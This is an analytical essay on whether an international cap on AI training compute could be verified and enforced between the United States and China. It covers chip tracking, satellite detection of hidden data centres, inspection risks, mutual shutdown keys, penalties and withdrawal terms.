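*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks for inspectors: checking that monitored sites obey the rules, tracking new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. The eight proposals it compares deal mostly with the first task. The paper considers only whether each task is technically possible, and leaves out law, cost to business and national pride.

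The first task is the easiest to guarantee, though it may be expensive. Inspectors could combine cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of the operator's declared work. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, they could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off. That would prevent a violation, but the site would earn nothing while they were off.

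Inspectors also have to distinguish training a model from running a finished one. With 2025 methods, training needed much faster connections between chips, so slower cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. This difference is shrinking, because reinforcement learning spends much of its compute on running the model to produce attempts at a task. Training can also now be done over slower connections. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by frontier standards, but a treaty that relied on slow cables could become obsolete.

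Ansari graded 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table gives the main ones.

| Readiness in April 2026 | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Ready now | Inspections of data centres; power monitoring; cloud companies' billing records; software that recognises training from power and network data |
| Needs engineering, but no basic research | Registries of chips; software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays; identity checks on cloud customers |
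| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant counters that record a chip's total computation; cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model; off-switches inside chips |
| No prototype | Training runs that start only when several governments approve |

The mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least developed. According to an estimate Ansari cites, chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop counters and similar features, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. If they started in January 2027, the new chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, a treaty would depend mainly on people and on equipment outside the chip.

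Even the mechanisms that are ready have limits. The software that recognises training was 95 per cent accurate in tests, so it would misjudge about 50 of every 1,000 jobs, and inspectors would have to check the doubtful ones. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise its jobs.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes more hopefully that governments could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative technology. Some tools may also arrive sooner because they are needed for export controls. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe methods that the United States could introduce in about a year to check where chips are, who uses them and for what purpose. They suggest these methods could also help monitor an international agreement. But they designed them for the US Commerce Department,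 exporters and accredited auditors, and China is unlikely to trust an American agency's reports about American data centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten think the second task, tracking new chips, is also feasible, because so few companies make advanced chips, memory and lithography machines. Governments could halt production at any factory they couldn't monitor. Their argument is convincing for factories in Taiwan and South Korea, but Beijing would have to admit foreign monitors to the factories it is building to escape American control. Tracking would also begin only when the treaty did, so it would miss chips that had already been smuggled.

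### Finding undeclared chips

Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for the third task come from Epoch AI, which had identified the facilities holding about 15 per cent, or 3 million, of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would still leave around a million unaccounted for, enough for 100 sites of 10,000 chips each. The share in identified facilities is low partly because the search used public sources and looked only for large sites. Governments that could demand sales records and use their intelligence agencies would find many more.

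Satellites can pick out large data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. In the one analysis that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a computer program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. It missed all the smaller ones, but the sample included only four of them. Electricity records also become less useful below about that size, because there are many more sites to check. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and many other businesses use as much electricity as the smaller ones.

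The table shows what satellites could detect at sites of each size, and how long each site would take to reach two possible caps on training compute if its chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power (megawatts) | Visible cooling equipment | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 | A very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 9½ months |
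| 10,000 | About 10 | Equipment unusual for a building of its size | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | About 1 | Similar to a hospital's or hotel's | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | About 0.1 | Ordinary air conditioning | 9½ months | About 790 years |

A higher cap is much easier to verify. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would prohibit only training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which would require a site that satellites can easily see. But developers could still train models with 50 times the compute of GPT-4. The cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose is far lower, and a site that satellites might well miss could exceed it in a month.

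A single breach of that size wouldn't matter much today, because a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be well behind the frontier. The danger grows as algorithms improve. If compute needs keep falling threefold each year, a job that takes 10,000 chips now would take 1,000 in about two years and 100 in about four. More sites would then be able to break the rules, so the first two tasks would cost more, but inspectors would still know which chips to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the third task to fail first, because inspectors would be looking for buildings that no longer stood out from their neighbours. Even now, they could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government hid it. They also caution that intelligence agencies may be able to detect more than published research shows.

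How long the treaty lasted would therefore depend on how well it slowed research, which is even harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft treaty wouldn't require anyone to declare a cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so researchers would eventually need bigger and more visible tests.

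It may be easier to watch the researchers, since perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms, including rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, auditors stationed inside companies, and AI systems that review code for banned work. Scher guesses informally that making the research illegal would cut the effort behind it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress slowed to a tenth of its usual rate, the hundredfold fall in compute needs would take about 42 years instead of four. That estimate may be too optimistic, because AI systems could be doing much of the research by the time a treaty took effect, and they are far easier to copy and hide than people.

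### What inspection would reveal to a rival

A state may refuse inspection even when inspectors could verify its compliance. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that monitoring thorough enough to show compliance can also reveal things that make the state easier to attack. If no level of access can show compliance without creating too much of this risk, rivals keep arming even though both would be better off with a deal. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the arms competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

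Suppose a limit on AI would bring each government 10 units of benefit, and that inspectors' access runs from level 0 to level 10. Each level adds 10 percentage points to the chance of catching a serious violation, but also does 2 units of harm by exposing secrets. If each side insists on a 70 per cent chance of catching the other, access has to be at level 7. The harm is then 14 units, which exceeds the benefit, so neither signs. If better tools halved the harm from each level, the total would fall to 7 units and both would gain by signing.

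The harm could be especially large for AI, since an inspector might be able to copy a model's weights. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also give the United States and China a full register of each other's clusters, updated every 90 days, which a general in either country would see as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues say that gathering chips into fewer sites would make them easier to disable if a country broke the agreement.

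Cryptography may reduce the harm. Lawfare explains that one party can run an agreed program on its private data and give the other a result it can check, without revealing the data. For a compute cap, the result might show only whether any run at a site had exceeded 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Nvidia's H100 already has some of the necessary hardware, but Ansari reports that it could not yet protect work spread across many chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands. Military data centres would need much stronger protection before their owners let foreign equipment inside.

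Twelve Chinese and Western researchers address Coe and Vaynman's problem in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026. They suggest turning broad goals into concrete claims that another country can check. This should help because inspectors need to see less to check a narrow claim. The paper discusses verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Plausible examples are, respectively, inspectors, cryptographic records of a training run, and monitoring equipment built into a data centre.

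Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could develop verification technology that both trust. This matters most to China because many proposals rely on security features in American chips. But they acknowledge that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that a practical arrangement needs more research, testing and contact with governments. Their paper is evidence that experts from both countries can work together on verification, but not that either government would accept the access that a limit on compute requires.

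### Who could punish the United States or China?

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country accused of cheating has five days to explain itself. The executive council can then order an inspection within 24 hours, demand that the country surrender hardware, or call for sanctions. But the council needs consensus and would begin with only two members, the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member has no right to refuse a short-notice inspection, but according to Scher no member has ever requested one. Appealing to the UN Security Council would not help, since both countries have a veto there too.

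The draft lets a member act alone if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. It may sabotage, seize or even bomb the facilities as a last resort, and the other members promise not to treat this as aggression. That threat could frighten a small country, but it is much less believable against a nuclear power, because few governments would risk nuclear war to stop a training run whose results they couldn't predict.

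Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could punish a country that broke the treaty by refusing to supply chips or the machines that make them, but the chips already in American and Chinese data centres would keep working. All three also rely on the United States for their security. If either great power cheats, the most likely penalty is therefore that the other resumes training above the limit, and that threat deters cheating only if inspectors would discover it quickly.

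Mutual shutdown keys could provide a faster penalty. Each AI chip would regularly need a new electronic licence, valid only if both governments had signed it. If Washington caught Beijing cheating, it could withhold its signature, and China's chips would stop or slow down. One design that Ansari describes would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Scher and colleagues mention mutual killswitches as an option but leave them out of the draft's text.

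The keys would make cheating less attractive because a country that cheated could lose its computing power before it had built a lasting lead. They would not stop chips that lacked the feature or that nobody had declared. A complete shutdown on both sides would also take more from the United States, which had about five times as much AI computing power as China in May 2025. Either government might be tempted to use its key in a quarrel over Taiwan or trade. Designers would also have to decide whether the chips keep running when one government doesn't answer. If the chips stop, either side can halt the other's economy by staying silent, and if they keep running, the penalty disappears. Ansari thinks many states would refuse to let any rival hold such power.

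### Raising the limit and leaving

Finke considers how an agreement on training compute should end. Governments might raise the cap because AI has become safer to develop, or one of them might simply want to leave. Finke calls a test for when to raise the cap a "relaxation condition", and looks for one that tracks the danger, is easy to check, leaves governments enough freedom and has worked before.

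A condition for lifting a cap on training compute should be easy to verify, track the danger and be hard to manipulate, but these aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it has no connection with the danger, and companies could spend the preceding months preparing to race. Progress in safety research is a better guide to the danger, but experts would disagree about whether it was sufficient. A period without AI accidents is easier to measure, but it would reveal little about models above the cap, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose.

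Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties couldn't accept its proposals, they could agree to extend the limit for two years or let it end. A government that wanted to escape the limit could therefore wait and refuse to extend it. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement with no end date. The United States and China would both have to approve any lasting increase in the cap, so either could keep the other under it indefinitely. Finke's version should therefore be easier to sign, but also more likely to lapse.

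Both proposals let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Finke suggests four months' notice, so that if a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap and started to build a data centre, members would be free to respond before it was finished. The fastest plan for a gigawatt site takes 12 months, but a company has built a frontier data centre in about four. Four months' notice is fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

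A short notice period favours the country with more computing power. Once the notice expired, the United States could restart training with several times as many chips as China, so China would have more to fear from an American withdrawal than the United States would from a Chinese one. Scher and colleagues would therefore require a departing country to give 12 months' notice and to give up or disable every covered cluster before it leaves. Earlier arms treaties were much less strict and let Japan and the United States leave with their weapons. A great power that had decided to leave would probably keep its chips anyway, but inspectors would see it refuse to give them up, so the other side would have months of warning that it intended to resume training.

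### The draft on the five tests

The draft by Scher and colleagues clearly passes both tests of how demanding an agreement is. Frontier developers' current plans depend on training runs far above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so a government that enforced the cap would have to stop work that companies had already paid for. The US government would probably also have to compensate the owners of any chips it took. The strongest state would also have to give up its lead, which no AI agreement signed so far has required.

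The draft does less well on detection. Inspectors could probably catch a very large secret site, but they might miss one with 1,000 chips, and the council's veto could keep them out of places they suspected. The draft's penalties are strict for weak countries but lenient for the United States and China, the two that matter most. Downs and colleagues found that deeper agreements need stronger penalties. These two countries would accept a very deep limit, yet if either broke it, it would have little to fear except the other's return to the race. Shutdown keys would help, but nobody has built them.

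No one can test whether the agreement would outlast a change in interests before it is signed. The greatest strain would probably come if one government decided that superintelligence was safe enough to build and the other disagreed. The draft would let the cautious government keep the cap in place, and the confident one could then leave. A shared belief in the danger would have to provide most of the incentive to comply that penalties provide in other treaties.

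The conditional treaty gives a country less reason to cheat, because a developer with a safe model would lose some time and secrecy rather than the model itself, so modest penalties might be enough to deter cheating. But the treaty would constrain developers very little if the audits only repeated tests that companies already ran. How much it constrained them would depend on how often the institutes stopped a model that a company wanted to finish.

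Scher and colleagues accept that governments lack the political will for the agreement they propose, and describe stages that could lead up to it. The first stages are joint declarations, channels between officials and limited disclosures about chips. The American and Chinese talks of 2026 have begun to produce some of these, but both governments give up little by taking such steps, so they are weak evidence that either would accept a cap. A later stage, in which the two countries test ways of verifying how chips are used, would be stronger evidence. They could start with one commercial data centre in each country, where a failed test would expose few secrets and neither side would have to give up its competitive position.
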